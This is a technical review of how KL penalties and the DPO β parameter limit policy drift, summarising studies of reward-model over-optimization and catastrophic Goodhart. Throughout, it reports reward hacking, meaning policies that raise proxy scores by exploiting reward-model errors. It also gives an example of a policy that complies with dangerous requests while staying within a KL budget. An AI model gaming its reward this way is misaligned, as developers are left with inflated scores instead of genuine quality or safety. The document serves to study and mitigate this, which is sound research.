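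Gao and colleagues warn that the results might not transfer to human judges. The gold and proxy models may have correlated errors because both are reward models of the same family. Human labels also differ from what people want, and an experiment that treats the labels as the truth can't measure that difference.

### The penalty acted like early stopping

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL, the gold score was the same whatever the coefficient. A larger coefficient made the run settle at a lower KL, but a run without a penalty reached that KL earlier, with the same gold score. A developer could therefore have got the same quality by stopping the unpenalized run at that KL.

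The proxy score did depend on the coefficient, with penalized policies scoring higher at equal KL. We would expect this from the theory in the previous section, since the penalized objective rewards getting the most score from each nat. Gold reward was no higher, so the extra proxy score came entirely from the proxy's errors. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold, Gao and colleagues left it out of all their other PPO runs.

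A penalty can still be useful for slowing the growth of KL. Without one, the KL in these runs grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a developer who stopped late could overshoot the peak by a lot. But slowing that growth helps only if the developer knows where to stop, and finding the peak required a gold score that real projects don't have.

Gao and colleagues caution more than once that they had seen some evidence that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and that they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows the growth of KL, and they could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty.

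A later experiment, in a different setup and with newer models, also found that adding a KL penalty didn't prevent reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a much larger gold judge, the 120-billion-parameter open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They trained Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge that had learned from the gold judge's scores. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response with the average of several responses to the same prompt and so needs no value network. With KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, all the policies showed similar reward hacking under the gold judge. The experiment compared coefficients rather than policies at equal KL, so it doesn't retest the exact claim about early stopping.

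*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that shrinking the region around the reference leaves the objective unchanged, so training still maximizes the same faulty score, only over fewer policies. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a KL coefficient of 0.02 throughout and, in some runs, subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The penalty shortened the responses, as intended, but also made the model express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy held up. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had started. The KL coefficient, which was the same in both cases, didn't stop the policy from drifting in a harmful direction once the reward favoured it.

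Some researchers have therefore tried limiting something other than KL. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two rewards, one for overlap with a human reply and one for matching its intent. Their evaluation score, an average of other text metrics, rose and then fell as either reward or the KL grew. They call the reward value at which the decline begins a proxy point. The best point for both rewards together differed from the two they had found separately, because the rewards are correlated.

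One method from Moskovitz and colleagues reverses the usual roles of reward and KL. It requires each reward to reach its proxy point, the end of its useful range, and go no further, and it looks for the policy with the lowest KL that meets this requirement. The budget is then in units of reward, and there is no benefit to exceeding it. Moskovitz and colleagues report better evaluation scores with their constrained methods. However, finding the proxy points requires the ground-truth evaluation, which a developer would also need to find the best KL. Their evidence comes from one small model and automatic metrics.

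Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, question whether staying near the reference is the right aim, because the reward model needs to be accurate where the policy ends up, and that could be far away. Their method penalizes the squared size of the policy gradient, which steers training away from narrow peaks where a small change in the model's parameters would sharply change its reward. They argue that such peaks often come from reward errors. In their experiments, the method did better than a KL penalty on preference and mathematics tasks. The supporting proof assumes that responses are continuous, which text is not, and doesn't rule out broad regions where the reward is wrong.

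The same paper found that periodically resetting the reference used in the KL penalty improved training on a summarization task. Gao and colleagues varied only the penalty's coefficient, so their early-stopping result doesn't show that every way of applying a KL penalty is equivalent to stopping early. Another option is to improve the reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) tested combinations of several reward models in a setup based on Gao and colleagues' setup.

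### Equal KL does not mean equal optimization

Gao and colleagues did not estimate the KL of best-of-n from samples. They used a formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula is easy to derive if no two responses tie and every response has negligible probability. Let u be the share of the reference's responses that a given response beats. For a random reference response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the ratio of a response's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the reference. The KL is the average logarithm of this ratio under best-of-n, log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. Since E[log u] is −1/n, the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n.

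For a language model, the formula gives an upper bound on the KL, because some responses are likely enough to appear more than once among the n samples. In the example with responses A, B and C, best-of-2 gives them probabilities of 0.25, 0.56 and 0.19. The true KL is 0.14 nats, while the formula gives 0.19. With n = 1,000, the policy almost always answers C, and the true KL is 2.30 nats, while the formula gives 5.91. The bound holds in general because treating many outcomes as one can't increase the KL. It should be close to the true KL for long, open-ended answers, where exact repeats are rare, but it can be far too high for a yes-or-no question.

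Even exact KL values would not be comparable between best-of-n and PPO. The KL of best-of-n grows with log n, so going from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000 adds only about 4 nats. PPO moves the policy a little further at every step, including in ways that don't affect quality. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it through over-optimization. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak. They conclude that KL is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods have optimized. A KL budget that suits best-of-n could stop a PPO run long before its gold score peaks.

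A harmless change can have a larger KL than a harmful one. Suppose the reference opens 1% of its answers with a particular greeting. A policy that always uses this greeting, and otherwise writes as the reference would after it, has a KL of 4.6 nats, but its answers are no better or worse in substance. Now suppose the reference refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time. A policy that always complies, with the same kinds of answers the reference gives when it complies, has a KL of 2.3 nats on that prompt. If such requests make up one prompt in a thousand and nothing else changes, the average KL is 0.0023 nats, which is within any practical budget for the average.

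### When reward errors have heavy tails

In the worst case, even a budget close to zero offers no protection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the reward model's error. Their main result concerns heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are rare but not rare enough. Formally, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

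$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

Financial returns are a familiar example of a heavy-tailed distribution. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any reward level and any KL budget above zero, some policy exceeds that reward while staying within that budget.

The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a threshold t and raising the probability of all responses scoring above t until their total probability is c/t. Each of them scores at least t, so together they add about c or more to the average score. As t grows, the policy produces these responses less often, but their scores rise enough to compensate. The KL is roughly c/t times the log of the factor by which their total probability increased.

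The following values show why the tail matters. They come from the construction with c = 10, applied to a heavy-tailed error distribution, where the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, and a light-tailed one, where it is e⁻ᵗ.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

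The average reward rises by about 15 in every heavy-tailed case and about 10 in every light-tailed one. The KL divergence needed for this gain is always about 10 nats with the light tail but falls to almost zero with the heavy tail.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true utility is light-tailed, any gain in utility goes to zero as the KL does. Together, these results mean that a policy can have an enormous proxy reward, almost no KL and no more utility than the model it started from, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because a policy with almost no KL incurs almost no penalty. The closed-form optimum from the previous section is also undefined, since its normalizing constant Z would be infinite.

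The result needs fairly few assumptions. The average reward under the reference model must be finite, and the reward must depend only on the finished text, as in ordinary RLHF. The error doesn't have to be independent of the utility. A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards can't have a true heavy tail. The result therefore matters in practice only if the rewards behave as if they were heavy-tailed up to scores high enough to matter.

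The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the KL, and might then still improve utility. They are more worried about training with a fixed KL target, like that of Ziegler and colleagues. Once the policy has reached the target, it can still raise its average score by making rare, extreme responses more extreme. To keep the KL constant, it must either give up some ordinary quality or produce the extreme responses less often, and when scores are already very high, giving up ordinary quality reduces the reward less. Their argument about fixed targets is informal and concerns a toy model.

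A KL penalty works much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. If utility also has no upper limit, the optimal policy's utility grows without bound as the developer lowers β.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, which has light tails. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but a policy that starts from a chat model would rarely produce such text.

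They also searched for sequences with extreme rewards, using a method normally used to find jailbreaks. The best sequence they found for Starling scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts. Llama would produce that sequence with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out heavy tails, but these two models show no clear sign of them.

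If the proxy's errors are light-tailed, something other than heavy tails must explain why the gold score falls in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. They show that when gold rewards are normally distributed and the proxy adds independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the expected gold score, so this kind of noise can't cause the decline. The gold score just rises by less than the proxy score, and by half as much if the two variances are equal. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, a proxy might learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues suggest a compatible explanation, that large errors tend to occur on responses with low utility.

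They give an example in which selecting on a proxy fails under mild conditions. Let utility follow a standard normal distribution. For responses with utility between −1 and 1, the proxy has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 4, and for all others it has no error. The proxy is therefore right on average at every level of utility, and its errors have light tails. Yet as we select for higher proxy scores, the average utility of the selected responses approaches zero, the same as with no selection, because almost all extreme scores come from large positive errors on responses with middling utility.

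The previous section's bound on drift relied on clipping the reward. Clipping also removes heavy tails, but it doesn't remove this kind of dependence, and it can introduce a new error when true values are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent that, with clipped rewards, would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

### How the budget should grow with the preference data

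Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, propose one, and note that other researchers have found the same rise and fall under DPO. Their model is a simple one. There is a large pool of possible responses, with gold rewards drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. The developer has M comparisons, chosen without knowing the rewards, and a budget of K nats. Then the average gain in gold reward satisfies

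$$\text{gain} \le s\,\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The bound combines two limits. The first is that a policy K nats from the reference can't gain more than s√(2K), even if the developer knows every reward exactly. This limit accounts for the square-root rise at the start of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. The second comes from the data. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so the policy can at best pick the best of roughly 2pM random draws. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most s√(2 log N) above their mean.

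Raising the budget up to the data limit makes fuller use of the data, but raising it further brings no additional guaranteed gain. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a budget that grows like log(pM), which increases by about 2.3 nats with ten times as much data and by about 0.7 nats with twice as much.

These figures show how fast a budget should grow, but they don't determine its starting size. Suppose p is 1% and there are 100,000 comparisons. The upper bound on the gain stops rising at 7.6 nats, but the gain that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable, up to a constant factor, stops rising at 1.5 nats. In a real project, p is also unknown. Going from 100,000 to a million comparisons would raise the upper bound by only 14%, so by this theory buying more data of the same kind soon becomes an expensive way to improve a model.

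The theory also predicts that gold reward levels off as the KL budget grows, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it declines. The theory's proofs use an ideal proxy, which scores each response at its expected gold reward given the data. Such a proxy doesn't overrate unfamiliar responses, so the excess budget neither raises nor lowers gold reward. Real reward models can overrate them, in which case too large a budget lowers gold reward.

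Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL of about 8 nats. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. These two curves are hard to tell apart because log M only about doubles over this range, from 6.4 to 12.6. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) did better in the tests.

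This is good evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly. It is weaker evidence for the budget rule, because the main fits are to the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs. The experiments also reweighted or selected responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and a model supplied all the labels. PPO reaches its peak at a much higher KL than best-of-n, so a developer can't use a KL budget in nats from best-of-n for PPO.

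The theory assumes that the developer chooses all the comparisons in advance. It could help more to collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them than to use a larger fixed dataset. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their RL curve. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gold score is higher than with a single stage by b·d·log k. At the distance where the single-stage score peaks, the gain from one stage is b·d, and four stages would give about 2.4 times that gain.

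The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage and that the distances √KL add up. The distances nearly add up in the three-response example, where two stages of 0.26 and 0.21 nats gave a total of 0.92 nats. The square roots for the two stages sum to 0.97, and the square root of the total is 0.96. The assumption that a and b stay the same is harder to defend, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the stages become too short.

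## What does β do in DPO?

In PPO training, β multiplies a KL estimate that the training code computes from the policy's own responses. DPO samples no responses during training, so it has no such estimate for β to multiply. The derivation of the DPO loss shows what β does instead.

### Where β ends up in the loss

The derivation starts from the closed-form best policy for a given β, solved for the reward:

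$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The normalizing constant Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, so no one can compute it for a real model. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) therefore appears in both rewards and cancels:

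$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

Δ is the margin, and the probability that a person prefers y_w to y_l is σ(βΔ). DPO replaces π\* with the policy in training and adjusts that policy to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The DPO loss for one pair is therefore −log σ(βΔ). β, which set how much reward was subtracted per nat of KL in the original objective, now multiplies the margin in a loss that has no KL term.

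β still determines the KL if the data cover every pair of responses, there are enough labels to show how often people prefer each response, and training reaches the optimum. Suppose people's choices among responses A, B and C follow the scores 0, 1 and 2, so that 73% prefer C to B. The policy predicts 73% when βΔ = 1, so the margin of C over B is 1 nat at β = 1 and 2 nats at β = 0.5. Together, the margins for all the pairs determine the whole policy, which is the same one PPO would ideally reach. It is 0.26 nats from the reference at β = 1 and 0.92 nats at β = 0.5. Lambert's statement that β sets the KL distance in DPO is correct under these conditions.

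Real preference data fall well short of that. If a share p of people prefer y_w, the loss is lowest at

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With p = 75%, the best margin is 11 nats at β = 0.1 and 110 nats at β = 0.01. However, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) points out that preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt. A single judgment gives the same loss as a unanimous one, with p = 1, so no finite margin is best, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever β is. The margin the model reaches depends on the optimizer, the length of training and what the model has learned from other pairs.

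The β in DPO also depends on how noisy people's choices are, so it isn't quite the KL coefficient of the RLHF objective. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, writes that coefficient as λ and models the probability that people prefer y_w to y_l as σ((r_w − r_l)/s), where a larger s means noisier choices. The DPO derivation then gives β = λ/s. Preference data can't separate λ from s, because λ = 0.1 with s = 1 gives the same loss as λ = 0.2 with s = 2. If people's choices are noisier on some prompts than on others, a single β implies a larger KL coefficient on the noisier prompts.

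### The size of each update

Training follows the gradient of the loss, and differentiating the loss with respect to the margin gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The minus sign means training increases the margin. β appears twice in this expression, with opposite effects. The β in front scales every update, so a smaller β makes the policy move more slowly. The β inside σ determines how large the margin must be before the updates fade, so a smaller β lets the policy move for longer.

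| Margin in nats | Gradient size, β = 0.1 | Gradient size, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.0048 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0.0038 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.0027 |

At the start of training, the gradient with β = 0.1 is ten times as large as with β = 0.01. The two are equal at a margin of about 31 nats, and beyond that the smaller β gives the larger gradient. The larger β could therefore move the model further in a short run but less far in a long one.

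People expect a smaller β to allow more drift because they consider only the slower fading. To show the other effect, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences from NVIDIA with about 36,000 training pairs. He used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes each parameter by the gradient times a fixed or scheduled learning rate, with the same learning-rate schedule for every β. The first measured gradients were proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range, as the formula predicts.

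After six passes through the data (epochs), the KL averaged over four or five random seeds was 0.04 nats per token at β = 0.0005, 0.35 at β = 0.001, 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. The smallest β should have allowed the most drift, but it produced by far the least. The other three distances are large. Over a 500-token answer, 0.83 nats per token adds up to 415 nats, and Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a third of a nat per token in their 24-token experiment.

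### A formula for where training stops

Kruzhilov explains the rise and fall with a simple model of when training stops. Suppose that updates on a pair stop mattering once the gradient falls below some tolerance τ, which stands for noise, a shrinking learning rate and a limited number of steps all at once. Setting β σ(−βΔ) equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau$$

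He estimates from the shape of his measurements that τ is about 0.00064. With this value, the formula gives the following results for three of the values he tested.

- At β = 0.001, the gradient is β/2 = 0.0005 at the start. This is already below τ, so training should never get going.
- At β = 0.002, β/τ is 3.14. Subtracting 1 and taking the logarithm gives 0.76, and dividing by 0.002 gives a margin of 380 nats.
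- At β = 0.01, β/τ is 15.7. The logarithm of 14.7 is 2.69, and dividing by 0.01 gives 269 nats.

The margin is largest at about 4.6τ, or β ≈ 0.003. It peaked in nearly the same place in a wider sweep with one to five seeds per setting. Each run in that sweep was measured at the epoch where the policy best separated preferred from rejected responses in held-out pairs.

| β | Margin from the formula | Measured average margin | KL per token |
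|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | none | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | none | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 380 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 429 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 269 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 103 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The formula gets the shape roughly right but the values wrong. Most of the measured margins are about a third of the predicted ones, which Kruzhilov attributes to comparing an upper limit for a single pair with an average over many. At β = 0.001 the formula predicts no training, yet the policy drifted as far per token as Ziegler and colleagues had intended theirs to. Kruzhilov also estimated τ from the same sweep, so the match in shape shows that the formula is consistent with the data but doesn't test its predictions. The formula is still convincing as a rough explanation of why drift falls off at both ends of the sweep.

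In Kruzhilov's model, τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate. Doubling the learning rate therefore halves τ, which raises the predicted margin from 380 to about 830 nats at β = 0.002, from 269 to 341 at β = 0.01, and from 50 to 57 at β = 0.1. Changing the learning rate thus also changes the drift, and the effect is largest when β is small.

### Equal losses can hide different distances

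The DPO loss depends only on the product βΔ, so a developer can't tell from the loss alone how far the policy has moved. A margin of 100 nats at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 nats at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first policy has changed the odds between the two responses far more.

This also happens in real training. Kruzhilov trained the same Qwen model on UltraFeedback, about 61,000 pairs of responses scored by GPT-4. One group of runs used β = 0.01 and the other used β = 0.02 with half the learning rate. Each group had four seeds. After six epochs, the two groups had nearly the same validation loss (0.521 and 0.522), but their KLs were 0.81 and 0.28 nats per token.

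On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares responses with those of a reference model, the group with the higher KL won 49% of comparisons after a correction for length, while the group with the lower KL won 62%. The higher-KL group also did slightly worse on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model has followed instructions. Validation loss would have given a developer no reason to choose the better setting.

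The losses don't always match. In a similar comparison on HH-RLHF, a noisier preference dataset from Anthropic, the loss curves stayed visibly apart. But even there, you couldn't tell from the difference in loss that the KL differed about threefold by the end.

Kruzhilov proposes a rewritten loss that separates the two effects of β. It divides the DPO loss by β and subtracts a constant so that it starts at zero:

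$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

Since β is a positive constant, the same policy minimizes this loss as before. The gradient now starts at one half for every β, so a small β no longer slows training. With the same stopping rule, the final margin becomes (1/β) log((1 − τ)/τ), which always grows as β shrinks. The two policies with equal DPO losses of 0.313 now have losses of −38 and −19, so a developer can tell them apart.

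With plain SGD, the rewritten loss is equivalent to the original with the learning rate divided by β. Kruzhilov tested this on HelpSteer3 with eight pairs of runs and found no statistically significant difference on either benchmark. He presents the change as a clearer way to set the two quantities and does not claim that it beats a well-tuned DPO run. The rewritten loss also does not control KL, because it is still a function of the margin on stored pairs. In the UltraFeedback comparison, the rewritten losses differed by a factor of about two and the KLs by a factor of about three.

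The rewritten loss allows β to be zero. The loss is then −Δ/2, which is linear, so its gradient doesn't shrink as Δ grows, and only the optimizer and the length of training limit the margin. In Kruzhilov's experiments, this setting was less stable than any positive β.

### Most developers don't use plain SGD

Language-model developers usually train with AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its recent gradient size. If every gradient is ten times smaller, the divisor is too, and the update stays the same. The β in front of the gradient therefore cancels, leaving only the β inside σ.

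The cancellation fails when the gradients are so small that a constant in the divisor, normally 10⁻⁸, is no longer negligible. From his training logs, Kruzhilov estimates that this constant halved the first updates at a β of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B and about 10⁻⁵ for Mamba-2, a model with a different architecture. The β at which this happens falls as gradients grow during training. In his AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, policies with β of 10⁻⁶ or less stayed near the reference, while one with β = 0.001 learned normally. He concludes that AdamW cancels the effect almost completely when β is between 0.01 and 0.2, the range developers usually use.

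So a developer using AdamW with β = 0.1 shouldn't expect a smaller β to reduce the drift. Kruzhilov's surprising result applies to plain SGD at values of β far below the usual ones. The evidence for it is a single-author preprint from August 2026, whose experiments all used LoRA on models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters. His point about the loss applies more widely, because the loss depends on βΔ with any optimizer.

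Even in his SGD sweep, β had the expected effect above the peak. Between β = 0.01 and β = 0.075, the product of β and the KL per token stayed between 0.0049 and 0.0058, so doubling β roughly halved the KL. This pattern may not hold for other models or data, but it shows that β can have a fairly predictable effect when everything else stays fixed.

### Sweeps over more usual settings

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of β in direct alignment methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained open Pythia research models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs for one epoch. They used seven values of β with each of three losses, then measured the KL and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out prompts.

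The three losses differ in how they treat βΔ:

| Method | Loss for one pair | When the gradient reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βΔ) | Never, though it fades |
| IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) | (βΔ − 1)² | At Δ = 1/β |
| SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) | max(0, 1 − βΔ) | Once Δ reaches 1/β |

With all three, a lower β went with a higher KL at the end of training. The optimizer was RMSProp, which divides updates by recent gradient size much as AdamW does, so the β that multiplies the gradient should have mattered little here as well. This is probably the main reason the sweep shows the expected direction and Kruzhilov's shows a peak.

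Quality first rose and then fell as the KL grew, as Gao and colleagues had found with separate reward models. Their formula for PPO fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL. But a quadratic curve in the square root of the KL fitted about as well, so the fit is not evidence for the PPO formula in particular. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is too large to rank neighbouring settings. The rise and fall is more trustworthy because it appeared with several losses and model sizes, and again with DPO and SLiC on another model, Gemma 2 2B, trained on Anthropic's preferences.

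Most runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter model with a low β reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the epoch, then got worse as the KL kept rising. By their peak they had seen about 23,000 of the 92,000 pairs, none of them twice, so repeating the same data too often can't explain the decline.

With the same β, different models also moved different distances. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KLs than the larger ones and began to over-optimize almost at once. IPO generally ended at lower KLs than DPO for the same β, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimization. IPO's inventors had proposed its fixed target because they thought DPO's loss enforced the KL constraint poorly, and Rafailov and colleagues take this result as support for that target. It is fair evidence that a finite target limits drift. But a given β isn't equally strong in the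 two losses, so the comparison doesn't show that IPO gives better summaries at the same KL.

Policies with a low KL still relied on superficial features. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a sampled response predicted its log-ratio of policy to reference. Length was a better predictor in smaller models and, at every model size, in runs with a smaller KL. They suggest that a policy that can't move far from the reference relies on the simplest pattern in the data. A length penalty changed which KLs gave the best results but did not remove the decline.

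In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tried lower values of β on two 7-billion-parameter models already fine-tuned on demonstrations, one built on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. They trained both with DPO on UltraFeedback for up to three epochs and chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss in each run. The scores are length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates against GPT-4, in percent.

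| β | Mistral model | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | Degenerate output |

The best value was well below the 0.1 that the models' developers had used for DPO. But the best β for the Mistral model, 0.01, left Tulu 2 slightly worse than before any DPO training, and halving it to 0.005 made Tulu 2 unusable. The benchmark has only about 800 prompts, so some of the smaller differences are within noise, but the collapse of Tulu 2 is too large to be noise. It shows that a harmful β can be close to a good one.

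Liu and colleagues reported no KL values for the sweep, but they compared token probabilities before and after training. With a smaller β, more tokens had probabilities far from the reference model's, and a small share of tokens accounted for the most extreme changes. They think these extreme changes probably made the models unstable.

Too large a β can also leave a model giving the rejected response the higher probability. Before DPO, the Mistral model gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 44% of held-out pairs. To reverse the order in a pair, the margin must exceed the reference's preference for the rejected response. If the reference gives the rejected response a log-probability 30 nats higher, a margin of 11 nats leaves the order unchanged, although the implicit reward already ranks the pair correctly. At β = 0.1, the implicit reward ranked 72% of pairs correctly,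 while the policy's own probabilities ranked only 50% correctly. At β = 0.005, the figures were 77% and 70%.

### Why the same β leads to different distances

These results are consistent if β is one of several settings that affect the drift. With an ordinary optimizer and the other settings fixed, lowering β within the usual range raises the KL. But the size of the effect depends on the rest of the training setup, so a β value taken from another recipe is a poor predictor of the KL it will produce.

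On HelpSteer3, one of Kruzhilov's runs, with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0001, ended 0.008 nats per token from the reference. In the main sweep, a run with β = 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.0002 ended 0.019 nats per token away. The run with the smaller β drifted less than half as far, presumably because of its lower learning rate, but the two runs also used different training code and batch sizes, and each had only one seed.

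A change of model and data can also outweigh β. In two of his comparisons, both with a learning rate of 0.001, the run with the higher β drifted further. Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback ended at 0.81 nats per token with β = 0.01, while the older Qwen2.5-3B on HH-RLHF ended at 1.33 with β = 0.015. Because both the model and the data changed, we can't say which was responsible.

More training moves the model further, though most of the movement can come early. In the UltraFeedback runs with β = 0.01, the KL reached 0.47 nats per token after half an epoch and 0.81 after six epochs, so more than half of the movement came in the first twelfth of training. Saving checkpoints only at the end of each epoch would have missed that part of the run.

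Variants of DPO can also change the units of β. Khorasani and colleagues test a version that divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, so β multiplies nats per token instead of nats per response. For two 200-token responses with a margin of 20 nats, the length-normalized margin is 0.1 nats per token, and β would have to be 200 times larger to give the same loss. Khorasani and colleagues warn that scaling β this way does not give the two versions equal KL regularization.

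### How to work within a KL budget

A developer using DPO can still meet a KL budget by trying several values of β and measuring the KL that each produces. The measurement takes little compute. Kruzhilov used 2,048 responses, eight for each of 256 validation prompts, which is as many as Ziegler and colleagues sampled for two batches of PPO. This is accurate enough for large distances but not for very small ones. One of his estimates, for a policy that had barely moved, was negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be.

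Suppose the KL budget is 20 nats for a typical 200-token response, or 0.1 nats per token. In the HelpSteer3 sweep, β = 0.04 gave a KL of 0.130 nats per token and β = 0.075 gave 0.066. Interpolating on logarithmic scales suggests a β of about 0.05. Kruzhilov ran β = 0.05 with the same model, data and learning rate, but with different code and a smaller batch. The KL was 0.085 nats per token. So two runs would have been enough to choose a β for a third that used most of the budget without exceeding it.

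Trying another value of β requires a full training run, and one epoch on HelpSteer3 typically took Kruzhilov 12.4 hours. Saving several checkpoints per run makes better use of that time, especially if some come from the first quarter of the first epoch. Each checkpoint has its own KL, so the developer can discard those above the budget. Unlike PPO with a controller, DPO doesn't adjust β during a run, so if every checkpoint exceeds the budget, the developer has to start again with a larger β or a lower learning rate.

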